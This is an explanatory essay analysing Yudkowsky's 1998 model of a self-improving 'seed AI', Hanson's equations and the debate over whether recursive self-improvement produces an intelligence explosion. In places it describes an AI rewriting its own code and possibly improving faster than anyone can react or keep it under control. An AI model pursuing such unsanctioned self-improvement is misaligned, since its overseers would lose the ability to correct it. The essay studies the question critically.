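# Singularity Analysis curves: how intelligence, program efficiency and computing power are modelled to drive each other

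## The three quantities and what "singularity" means

Eliezer Yudkowsky's web page *Singularity Analysis* (1998) contains a short model of an artificial intelligence (AI) that improves itself. The model links three quantities: the AI's computing power, the efficiency of its program, and its intelligence. More computing power or a more efficient program makes the AI more intelligent, and a more intelligent AI can make its own program more efficient. Whether this feedback loop speeds up, holds steady or dies out depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before it. Later writers have studied the same question with equations and then with data, and they still disagree. Yudkowsky has since declared everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete, but economists' recent models of AI research use similar quantities.

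The question is practical in 2026 because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. In August, the AI company Anthropic estimated that they did about a quarter of its own AI research work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude from preliminary evidence that such automation could compress years of AI progress into months or less.

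### Power, efficiency and intelligence in a chess program

Computing power (P) is the number of operations per second available to an AI, or to the people and machines that improve it. Recent papers call it "compute". Program efficiency (E) is how much intelligence a program gets from a given amount of computing power. Intelligence (I) is the ability to solve problems, and the most important one here is how to make better AI. People dispute how to measure intelligence, so it helps to start with a narrower skill with an accepted scale.

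The Elo rating measures a chess player's strength, rising with wins and falling with losses. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player 100 points ahead should take about 64% of the points in a long match. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* explains. Its lists include some programs on more than one computer and some computers with more than one program, which makes it possible to look at computing power and program efficiency separately.

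Suppose first that the program stays the same and the computer gets faster. A contributor to the forum thread *When PC double speed how do we calculate the Elo Gained?* compared seven chess programs that the SSDF had rated on two machines, a 1.2 GHz Athlon running one thread (a single stream of calculation) and a 2.4 GHz Q6600 running four. The same programs gained an average of 112 Elo points from the extra computing power, enough to turn an even match into a 66% score. The contributor guessed that about 70 of those points came from the extra threads, which would leave about 40 for the faster chip.

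Program efficiency can rise while computing power stays the same. On one 3.6 GHz machine, SSDF (2020) rated three successive versions of the program Stockfish at 3484, 3525 and 3558. The margins of error run from about 25 to 48 points, so the last step could be luck, but the 74-point gain from Stockfish 9 to Stockfish 11 is slightly more than the margins can explain.

Program efficiency and computing power can also substitute for each other. SSDF (2019) rated the program Hiarcs 13.1 at 3100 on the Q6600 and its successor, Hiarcs 14, at the same 3100 on the much slower Athlon, with margins of under 30 points. If Hiarcs gains about as much from the faster machine as the seven programs in the forum comparison did, the newer version made up for a hardware disadvantage of roughly 112 points. In this sense, a more efficient program reaches the same playing strength with less computing power.

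However, a single number for efficiency can mislead, because which of two programs is more efficient can depend on how much computing power they have. One chess program might beat another on a phone but lose to it on a server, because the second program makes better use of extra search. Yudkowsky allowed for this by suggesting that one could define efficiency as a function that gives the intelligence a program reaches at each level of power or, equivalently, the power it needs to reach a given level of intelligence.

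Chess is in one respect a poor model of what Yudkowsky had in mind. Playing better chess does not make a program better at programming, so people still write its next version. Computing power and program efficiency increase playing strength, which does not in turn increase either of them.

### Feedback loops and Good's argument

A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as its input. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound and sends it through the amplifier again. The sound dies away if it comes back weaker on each trip, but if it comes back stronger, it grows into a howl until the amplifier can go no louder. Which of these happens depends on the loop gain, the ratio of the sound's strength after a trip to its strength before. For self-improving AI, the loop gain is the size of the next improvement divided by the size of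 the improvement that made it possible.

Older technologies have similar feedback loops. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, as Chan and colleagues note, but this did not lead to runaway progress in chips. They think AI may differ in how much of the work it could take over. As AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each improvement in software speeds up a larger part of the research that produces the next one.

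The statistician I. J. Good described such a loop in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined that researchers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educate it, teach it how it was put together, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". In the terms above, "more economical" is roughly efficiency and "larger" is power. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, which he defined in a footnote as far faster than had ever happened before in any science. His claim is about speed and does not involve infinity. He guessed 1978 as the date.

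Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) reprinted the core of it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

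Good's argument is sound up to its last step. His definition compares the first machine only with people, so it doesn't establish that each machine can design a better one. Even if each can, the resulting series of improving machines need not explode. Machines that score 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875 improve forever but never reach 2, because each gain is half the size of the last. An explosion requires further assumptions about the size of the gains and how long each takes, and Good's premises contain neither. In 1962 he conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. Most later work on the subject is an attempt to replace that judgement of the odds with something that can be calculated or measured.

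### Three things people mean by "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by growing without limit. The word entered the debate about technology through a conversation with John von Neumann. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled him talking about ever faster progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge later popularised the word. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first use of it in print to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg complained that writers often conflate several of the word's meanings. He counted nine, of which three matter here.

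Vinge himself used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction. He called it a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and expected it between 2005 and 2030. He reasoned that minds greater than human would control events, and that people cannot model such minds. He thought science-fiction writers had met this problem first, when they tried to write about such minds and could not work out what the future would look like. This meaning does not depend on a steep curve, because an AI that improved slowly and steadily could still end up beyond human understanding, and a very fast process can be predictable.

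Other people use "singularity" to mean very fast technological progress, exponential or faster. Sandberg lists the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil among them. In this sense, the singularity is a period with no exact date, because any date depends on how fast someone decides progress must be to qualify.

In the stricter mathematical sense, a singularity is a vertical asymptote, a date that a curve approaches while rising past every finite level. Writers on growth call this a finite-time singularity. The four quantities below all start at 1 and show how this differs from merely fast growth.

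| Year | Linear: add 1 every year | Exponential: double every year | Super-exponential without an asymptote: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on | Super-exponential with an asymptote at year 5: 5 ÷ (5 − year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | no value |

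Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, such as 2, so its percentage rate stays constant and no date on the curve is special. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, as it does in both of the right-hand columns. The quantity that multiplies by 2, then 3, then 4 becomes enormous, but its value is finite in every year.

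The curve with the asymptote grows by 25% in the first year, then by 33%, 50% and 100%, yet after four years it has only caught up with the linear column. It overtakes the exponential only about two months before year 5. It reaches 50 at year 4.9 and 500 at year 4.99, and at year 5 the formula divides by zero. Each doubling takes half as long as the last (2.5 years, then 1.25, then 0.625), so an endless series of doublings fits into five years. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on how its growth rate changes as the quantity grows, so the steepness of the graph is not evidence either way.

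From here on, "singularity" means a vertical asymptote in an equation unless otherwise noted. A model can have one without implying that anything in the world will become infinite. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible, and that the word has led some critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He thinks this is a mistake, because a model with an asymptote may fit growth well for a time and then fail as the date of the asymptote approaches, when factors the model leaves out take over. On that view, the asymptote indicates that something must change before that date, but not what. This seems right, though it also means that a good fit today is weak evidence about how far the growth will go.

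### The 1998 colloquium and the seed AI

Confusion over the word was one reason for the discussion that produced Yudkowsky's page. Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought talk about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. He records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen did, including Yudkowsky. Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 the discussion continued on the Extropians mailing list, which anyone could join. The extropians were a loose movement of technological optimists who hoped to overcome the biological limits of human life, and many already assumed that machines would become smarter than people.

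In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the list, Hanson observed that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Vinge then claimed only that superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim includes a growth rate. Hanson gave up on getting the focus he wanted and said that Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very abrupt takeoff, through intelligence spread over many small networked devices. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. In terms of the three quantities, this second outcome means that computing power keeps growing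 while program efficiency stalls.

Yudkowsky was more specific about the mechanism. On 7 September 1998 he posted *Coding a Transhuman AI* to the list, a half-finished design document of some 210 kilobytes, also titled "The Art of Seed AIs". About an hour later he announced *Singularity Analysis*, which was a third as long and drew conclusions from it. A seed AI is a program that people build to improve its own code. Yudkowsky (1999), in a post headed *Re: seed AI*, said that he had invented the term, and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Many programs learn by adjusting stored numbers in response to experience, but the instructions that make the adjustments stay as the programmers wrote them. A seed AI could change those instructions too, so unlike a chess program, it could use its intelligence to improve the program that produces that intelligence.

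Yudkowsky most wanted to answer a challenge from Max More, a philosopher and leading extropian. More was sure that AI would eventually reach the human level, but doubted that drastically superhuman intelligence would follow at once. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and he conceded several times on the page that More could be right. A self-improving AI might stall, quite possibly at exactly the human level, depending on how power, efficiency and intelligence affect one another.

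## The 1998 model: power and efficiency give intelligence, and intelligence gives efficiency

In the model, computing power is fixed in the short run. A seed AI has the machines its owners give it, and Yudkowsky pointed out that even an AI that spread across the whole Internet would hit a definite maximum. After that, its computing power would grow only as fast as people built better computers, which in 1998 meant doubling about every eighteen months. The AI can improve only its program until it is intelligent enough to improve chip design or invent faster ways of making computers.

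The remaining part of the model is the loop between efficiency and intelligence. Yudkowsky posted long extracts from the page as *Human AI to superhuman* (1998) on the evening he announced it. In them, he described the link from intelligence to efficiency as "non-obvious but monotonically increasing". In other words, more intelligence always brings more efficiency, but he could not say how much.

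A bottleneck is a stretch where more intelligence brings almost no more efficiency, so self-improvement stops. Yudkowsky placed it where the graph of efficiency against intelligence, whose slope is de/di, flattens out. (He wrote "the derivative of de/di", which would be the slope of the slope, but the rest of his sentence shows that he meant de/di.) An AI might get past a bottleneck by searching ten times as widely while running ten times as slowly, as if it had ten times the computing power. He doubted that this would be enough if the obstacle lay deep in the program's architecture.

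The Transcend Point is where each gain in intelligence yields enough efficiency to produce an equal or greater gain, "or at any rate an increment that sustains the reaction". Yudkowsky expected this to carry the AI to the Singularity Point, where it can increase its computing power as well as its efficiency, and both raise its intelligence further. He left open whether growth would then go on forever, reach infinity in finite time (a vertical asymptote), or die out at some level unimaginably far above human intelligence. If growth died out before that level, he called the point where it stopped an Inflexion Point instead.

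The page describes both links in the loop only in words, without data, graphs or formulas. Yudkowsky subtitled it "A Series of Educated Guesses".

### The loop gain is a product of two slopes

The model can be stated more exactly as two equations. The first, I = g(P, E), makes intelligence depend on power and efficiency, and the second, E = h(I), makes efficiency depend on intelligence. Treated as simultaneous equations, they only give a level of intelligence at which both hold and don't describe change over time. A trajectory requires the further assumption that each version of the AI writes the next. The intelligence of version 1 then sets the efficiency of version 2, which at fixed power sets the intelligence of version 2, and so on.

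Now suppose one version is slightly more intelligent than the version before it. The next gain is the size of this gain multiplied by

loop gain = ∂g/∂E × dh/dI.

Here dh/dI is the extra efficiency from a little more intelligence, which is Yudkowsky's de/di. The other slope, ∂g/∂E, is the extra intelligence from a little more efficiency while power stays the same. His definition of a bottleneck mentions only de/di, but the loop can also stall because ∂g/∂E is small. Suppose that 10 more points of intelligence let an AI make its code 5% more efficient. If that 5% adds 8 points of intelligence, the loop gain is 0.8 and the improvements die out. If it adds 11 points, the loop gain is 1.1 and the improvements grow, though de/di is the same.

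The table below starts with an improvement of 1 and keeps the loop gain constant.

| Loop gain | Size of the twentieth further improvement | Total after the twentieth | Total if the loop never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.012 | 4.95 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 13.2 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 21 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 64 | no limit |

At a loop gain of 0.8, the improvements are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, which add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5. At a loop gain of 1.1, the improvements keep growing, and the twentieth further improvement is about 6.7 times the first.

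The total is very sensitive to the loop gain when the gain is just below 1. At a gain of 0.99, the total would be 100. An AI that never reached a loop gain of 1 could still improve enormously before it stalled, so it wouldn't necessarily be harmless. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this. When he restated the argument a few weeks later in *AI big wins* (1998), he presumed that the gains would add up to a finite amount at constant power. He called a small total a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough. A finite total fits the idea of a Transcend Point only if the loop gain stays at or above 1 for a while and later falls.

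The phrase "sustains the reaction" may also cover a stranger case, in which the improvements are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The improvements keep shrinking, so the loop gain is always below 1, but it approaches 1 and the total eventually passes any level. The total grows very slowly, passing 5 at the 83rd improvement and 10 at the 12,367th.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) later illustrated the loop gain with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on k, the average number of neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose each time Fermi had a control rod pulled out further, and then levelled off. At k = 1.0006, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until he shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings,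 or roughly a 16,000-fold increase.

The doubling was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came from fission products that took time to break down. If k had been 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed therefore depends on both the loop gain and how long each trip round the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this generation time as a neglected part of the problem.

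Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance when his reactor would become self-sustaining, but Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that nobody understood minds well enough to make a similar calculation for AI.

### Architecture as the place to get stuck

Yudkowsky was more confident in 1998, when he expected a seed AI to get stuck on understanding its own architecture, the overall design of how its parts work together. An AI could tune its existing parts without this understanding, but it needed the understanding to write new abilities, and he thought it would then "go all the way".

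Yudkowsky had one precedent for his claim that architecture would be a bottleneck. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, used rules of thumb to discover new ones, including rules for improving its own. Its acknowledged weakness was that it could not program itself to work in new domains, which Yudkowsky took to be an architectural bottleneck. He had no precedent for his claim that architecture would be the last bottleneck, and said it was "just a guess".

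Hanson asked where the conclusions came from, if not from comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed the seed AI and was describing how he thought it would work. Two days later, he added that he would bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow the simple equation for a self-improving system. His predictions came from his model of the seed AI, and he used the equation only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies. The predictions are hard to check because nobody had built the seed AI, which was a half-finished design on a web page.

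### Max More's objection

More doubted that AI would jump quickly from human-level to drastically superhuman intelligence. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make themselves much smarter, and he saw no reason why AIs should do better. An AI might think faster than one person, but a community of researchers can divide up the thinking, and a fast AI would still have to wait for experimental results. More thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. In the model's terms, he was saying that the loop gain is low around the human level.

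Yudkowsky then strengthened the objection by pointing out that humans all operate at "pretty much the same level of intelligence". This may be a coincidence, or it may mark a universal bottleneck where any mind gets stuck. The level of all other known minds would therefore be a reasonable guess for where AIs would stop improving.

Yudkowsky answered that brains are not an example of the loop, because a person's intelligence does not wire that person's brain. Genes set up the process that does the wiring, and thinking harder does not improve it. We therefore cannot infer from human intelligence where a mind that could improve its own brain would stop. Another explanation he gave for why brains stopped growing was their energy use. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so evolution could have stopped enlarging it long before extra neurons ceased to be useful.

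This is a good answer to the argument from the sameness of humans, but a weaker one to More's own argument, which was about scientists. Scientists have been trying to understand intelligence with human-level minds, and they find it hard. An AI would face the same difficulty, even if it could apply what it learned to itself.

Yudkowsky replied that a "human-equivalent" AI would not really be equivalent to a human, because it would combine human understanding with the speed and precision of a computer. He imagined merging the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him in 1997. The merged Kasparov could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square and have a million moves examined in a fraction of a second. An AI could likewise have a module that handled code as the visual cortex handles sight, which human programmers lack. So the AI would probably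 be a much better programmer than its makers by the time it matched them at everything else. This seems plausible and is a reason to expect a higher loop gain for AIs than for people, but it does not show that the loop gain is above 1.

Hanson also objected that people pick the easy, big improvements first. A smarter creature is better at making any given improvement, but the remaining improvements are harder, and in human history the two effects have roughly offset each other. He thought that growth came mostly from many small improvements spread across a whole economy. The model leaves out the difficulty of the remaining improvements, because E = h(I) makes efficiency depend only on the AI's intelligence. If the remaining improvements get harder fast enough, the curve h flattens and the AI reaches a bottleneck.

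In 2013 Yudkowsky gave a pessimistic version of this argument, in which the return on a quantity of thinking, w, is only the logarithm of w. If w is 1,000, the return is about 6.908 (using natural logarithms). If the AI adds this return to its thinking and tries again, it gets about 6.915, which is almost no improvement.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson in 1998 that the history of AI consisted of "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, answered that half a dozen big insights would fit on one short page, and that anyone who understood the page would then be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which was clearly not so. He added that Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins. Yudkowsky wrote down five insights in a sentence each and said that Lenat was wrong. But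 he conceded that general relativity takes years to understand, though its central idea fits into two sentences. This concession somewhat supports Hanson's argument, since it suggests that a big insight is of little use without many smaller ones.

### Too little efficiency or too little power

Computing power affects more than the speed of the process. Yudkowsky thought that the Transcend Point almost certainly required some minimum of power, and that the amount might affect the curve as much as all the details of the architecture. Depending on its level, a limit on power could create a bottleneck at almost any level of intelligence. Nobody knew how much power a seed AI would need, so he considered two possibilities, measured against the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith, who investigated the brain's computing power for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15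 arithmetic operations per second are enough to match the brain at its tasks.

If programmers are much worse at designing minds than the process that wires the brain, their first seed AI might need 100 times the brain's computing power, or about 10^17 operations per second on Carlsmith's figure, and still be crude, slow and barely conscious. If it then became as efficient as the brain, it could do the same work with 1% of its power, leaving 99% for new abilities and wider searches. Yudkowsky thought that by the time the AI had used up this spare power, it would probably have found ways to free more.

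A hundredfold increase in usable power is between six and seven doublings, and how much they help depends on the curve g. The earlier chess comparison used a guess that doubling a chip's speed added about 40 Elo points. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add about 270 points, enough for a program to take about 82% of the points against its former self. This is a big improvement, but it happens once, and the AI must first make its code 100 times as efficient. The model was supposed to show whether it can do that. Yudkowsky said only that going further would be easy for such an AI once it had reached the Transcend Point.

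Now suppose that programmers are better at this than the process that wires the brain. Their seed AI might have human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's power. It would have no spare power to grow into, and its makers might already have found every improvement it could find. Its intelligence could then stay at the human level "through two or three additional doublings of power", or three to four and a half years at one doubling every eighteen months. Yudkowsky was sure that it would eventually get past that level, within ten years at most. By then its power would have grown about a hundredfold, to ten times that of a brain, but he did not explain why that would be enough.

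Less skilled programmers have a harder time building an AI, but if their AI ever becomes efficient, the result is more dramatic because it has far more computing power than it needs.

### The snap

Yudkowsky concluded that the most likely trajectory was a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards, rather than a steady increase". During the snap, the AI's intelligence would rise rapidly from below human level to well above it, then stop rising at a level high enough for the AI to invent fast ways of building computers. From then on, intelligence would increase computing power as well as efficiency. When Yudkowsky later listed these steps in order, he marked the snap and the new ways of building computers as guesses. He did not mark the earlier steps as guesses, in which an AI gets through the architectural bottleneck and reaches human intelligence, though these were hardly better established.

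Yudkowsky's argument for a snap was that each gain either sustains the next or doesn't. Hanson soon turned this reasoning into equations, which make it easier to criticise. He also objected that the past breakthroughs Yudkowsky cited, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, changed how fast things could grow but did not produce a sudden jump in level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years.

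There is now some evidence on how quickly AI passes through the human range in particular skills. Chess programs took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to get from the level of a human beginner to above the best human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Go programs took more than 30 years to cover the same range, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Programs that recognise what is in photographs took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

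These cases don't test the snap directly, because people made the improvements. They do suggest that the human range is wide in some skills, so an AI would have to improve a great deal to cross it. They also count against a universal bottleneck at the human level, at least for narrow skills. Chess programs, for example, don't seem to have been held up when they passed the best players. AI Impacts gives the best program's rating as 2902 in 2006, just above the best human rating, and 3558 in 2020.

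### The dates

Yudkowsky made his boldest forecasts on 18 September 1998. He thought that with computing power equal to the human brain's and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he could have an AI with transhuman scientific and technological abilities running within five years. With substantially less power, it would probably take ten. He expected the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. He believed humanity already had the resources for this and had "passed the point of no return in 1996".

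These forecasts can't strictly be judged right or wrong, because they assumed a Manhattan Project that Yudkowsky never got. His other dates are easier to judge. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set 2010 as the target for completing a seed AI and said that 2005 would be better. He called this a deadline, not the most likely date, because he feared that somebody would develop destructive nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) if AI did not come first. But *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes two predictions that were not deadlines, and neither came true. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and in 2001 he expected his own team's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

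AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records that a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky also pointed to a singularity in 2021, based on a calculation about computers that speed up their own improvement. By September 1998, he was saying that this scenario was only an illustration and did not describe a plausible situation.

Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked unflattering examples, and Yudkowsky was only about 19 when he wrote *Singularity Analysis*. The failures to build a seed AI still count against Yudkowsky's confidence that he knew how to design one, and that confidence was his main evidence in 1998 for the shape of the curve. They are weak evidence about what the loop gain would be if someone succeeded.

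He was arguably closer to the truth about computing power in 1998 than later. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a small team making an AI in a basement without needing much computing power. Garfinkel notes that huge amounts of computing power and data have since proved central to progress in AI. The 1998 page allowed for that possibility because it made the outcome depend on power as much as on architecture.

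Yudkowsky later disavowed everything he wrote up to 2002, including the page and the design behind it, but he kept the feedback loop. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) still expected a self-improving AI either to peter out or to "go FOOM", meaning to rise extremely rapidly. By 2013, Yudkowsky presented the alternatives more evenly. If k is below 1, AI runs out of easy discoveries and life continues much as before. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. If k is far above 1, a single AI may improve itself faster than anyone can react. He still defended the last outcome, but he now called the size of the returns an open problem and asked for formal models that evidence could rule out.

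## Hanson's equations and the claim that growth must be either flat or sharp

Hanson did not accept that feedback alone makes growth explode. In *AI big wins* (24 September 1998), he pointed out that positive feedback had long existed, and that people had long been redesigning AI programs, without any obvious break in history. Yudkowsky restated his model the same day, and Hanson offered to translate it into equations.

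He used P for computing power, I for intelligence and O for "optimization", which is roughly program efficiency. A prime marks a rate of change over time, so P′ is the speed at which computing power grows. An AI that worked only on its hardware would get P′ = F_P(P, O, I), while O and I stood still. The function F_P gives the speed of progress on hardware, which may depend on all three quantities. An AI that gave fractions a, b and c of its time to the three jobs would presumably get

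P′ = a × F_P(P, O, I)

O′ = b × F_O(P, O, I)

I′ = c × F_I(P, O, I).

Hanson called the functions A, B and C. Suppose an AI working full time could raise either O by 8 points a month or I by 4. If it split its time evenly between them, it would raise O by 4 points a month and I by 2.

In the model on Yudkowsky's page, power and efficiency together determine intelligence, whereas in Hanson's equations the AI can also work on its intelligence directly, for example by writing itself new abilities. Hanson also included time, so his equations can describe how fast the AI improves. He left the three functions unspecified, and the shape of the curve depends entirely on them.

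Yudkowsky replied "Exactly". In these terms, he said, the AI reaches a bottleneck when all three rates are zero, because it can no longer redesign its chips, optimize its abilities or design new ones. His one quibble, which he called minor, was that an AI's abilities limit how good a design it can produce, not how fast it can improve one. A dim AI might be able to design slow and stupid chips but not to improve on the chips people already make.

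Yudkowsky's quibble matters more than he suggested. In Hanson's equations, an AI of fixed intelligence can keep improving its code as long as F_O stays above zero, which tends to produce steady progress. On Yudkowsky's view, the AI would write the best code it could and then stop until it became smarter, so progress would tend to come in bursts. Yudkowsky nevertheless dropped the point and used Hanson's terms.

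He then simplified. As on his page, he held computing power constant. The AI would raise I until it got stuck, then raise O until it got stuck, and keep alternating. If it got stuck on both at once and could not improve its hardware either, that was a "triple bottleneck". For a spell of work on I alone, he added up the successive gains:

first gain = F_I(P, O, I)

second gain = F_I(P, O, I + first gain)

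third gain = F_I(P, O, I + first gain + second gain), and so on.

For example, let F_I be 0.2 × (6 − I) and let I start at 1. The gains are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, so the loop gain is 0.8 and intelligence rises towards 6 without passing it. Yudkowsky presumed that the total would be finite, as it is here. If F_I has no sudden jumps, the total can be finite only if F_I falls to zero at some level of intelligence. Otherwise, the total eventually passes any limit, though perhaps very slowly.

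### Testing the claim

Hanson asked why a sharp jump was plausible and not merely possible. Yudkowsky answered that for "any reasonable function" f, the equation y′ = f(y) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". Here y is the level of whatever is improving, and f(y) is how fast it improves at that level. This generalised his argument for a snap, which was that each gain either sustains the next or doesn't.

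The claim that growth must be either flat or sharp is false as a statement about equations. If f(y) = √y and y starts at 1, the solution is y = (1 + t/2)², which is 36 after 10 years and 121 after 20. The curve isn't flat, because the speed of improvement keeps rising. It isn't explosive either, because the percentage growth rate falls from 100% a year at the start to 17% after 10 years and 9% after 20. Other simple choices of f also give curves between the two extremes, as the rows below show for y starting at 1.

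| Speed of improvement, f(y) | y after 10 years | y after 20 years | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × (6 − y) | 5.3 | 5.9 | levels off at 6 |
| 1 ÷ y | 4.6 | 6.4 | never stops, but keeps slowing |
| 1 | 11 | 21 | adds the same amount every year |
| √y | 36 | 121 | speeds up, while percentage growth falls |
| y | 22,026 | 485 million | grows exponentially |

The square root also shows a problem with Yudkowsky's definition of the Transcend Point, which requires only that each gain be larger than the one before. If the AI improves in his discrete steps, the gains are 1, 1.41, 1.85, 2.29 and so on, which meets the definition. But the percentage increase in y shrinks with each step, from 100% to 71%, 54% and 44%. Improvement can therefore sustain itself indefinitely without a sharp upturn.

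For Yudkowsky's claim to hold, f must either fall to zero at some level, so that growth stops there, or rise enough faster than y to produce a vertical asymptote, as y² does. If exponential growth counts as sharp, f need only rise in proportion to y, but then "sharp" doesn't mean much, since it includes y′ = 0.02y, where y takes 35 years to double. Yudkowsky needed a reason to think that functions between these cases are not "reasonable".

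Hanson argued that if F_I is concave in intelligence, meaning that each extra point of intelligence adds less speed than the point before, growth is slower than exponential. If it is convex, so that each point adds more than the last, growth is faster than exponential, though it "may still be very slow for a long time". He reasonably asked why a strongly convex function should be more realistic, given that many functions are neither concave nor convex. His rule isn't quite right, because 1 ÷ y is also convex but gives growth that keeps slowing. Growth is faster than exponential if f(y) ÷ y, the percentage growth rate, rises as y increases, and slower if it falls.

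Yudkowsky replied by repeating his argument from earlier that day that an AI can't keep using the same optimization trick, just as no one could shrink Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, to a single byte by compressing it over and over. An AI that makes a small jump still has much the same methods, so its next gain is likely to be zero, but a big jump gives it enough spare power to redesign itself, which probably leads to another big jump.

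This argument is better than the one from y′ = f(y) because it gives a reason to expect small gains to die out and large ones to continue. But it assumes that the AI has only one trick. An AI with thousands of unrelated small tricks could use each once and improve steadily for a long time. Yudkowsky dismissed slow, line-by-line improvement as "a large jump in slow motion", but if slow growth can count as a jump, the claim that growth must be either flat or sharp is no longer about the shape of the curve.

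His last argument was that, because computers and brains work at such different speeds, it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if an AI's progress looked slow and steady to people. This has some force, because if self-improvement could take anything from a second to a million years, only a small part of that range would look like steady progress to a human observer. But he allowed that programmers may be unable to work on processes much faster or slower than they are. In that case they would mostly build AIs that improve at a pace they can follow, and steady progress would not be a coincidence.

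Yudkowsky still held this view a decade later. According to a summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he thought progress on a human scale extremely unlikely. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* asked how he could know that a steady trajectory was unlikely when he had also said that no mathematics could predict the trajectory. He replied that estimating the size of a gap is a different problem from predicting an exact path. That is true, but estimating this gap still requires some idea of which functions f are likely.

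Real feedback can produce steady growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They found that, across countries and periods, it grows by roughly constant amounts and not by constant percentages, like the row of the table where f(y) = 1. There is presumably some feedback, because better technology helps people invent more technology, but the increments don't get larger. The comparison with AI is loose because the inventors' intelligence did not grow with their technology, and Yudkowsky cared about the link between the two.

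### An asymptote 500 years away

Yudkowsky had also offered an equation for technological progress. If intelligence stays constant, he said, technology grows in proportion to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If technology also raises intelligence, and intelligence sets the rate of growth, he thought a more realistic model was t′ = e^t, where t is the level of technology. Using y for technology instead, so that t can stand for time, gives y′ = e^y, whose solution reaches infinity in finite time.

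The equation doesn't follow from his premises. If intelligence equals technology and sets technology's percentage growth rate, then y′ = y². With this equation, y still reaches infinity in finite time, so the mistake doesn't affect his conclusion, but it suggests that he chose the exponential for its shape.

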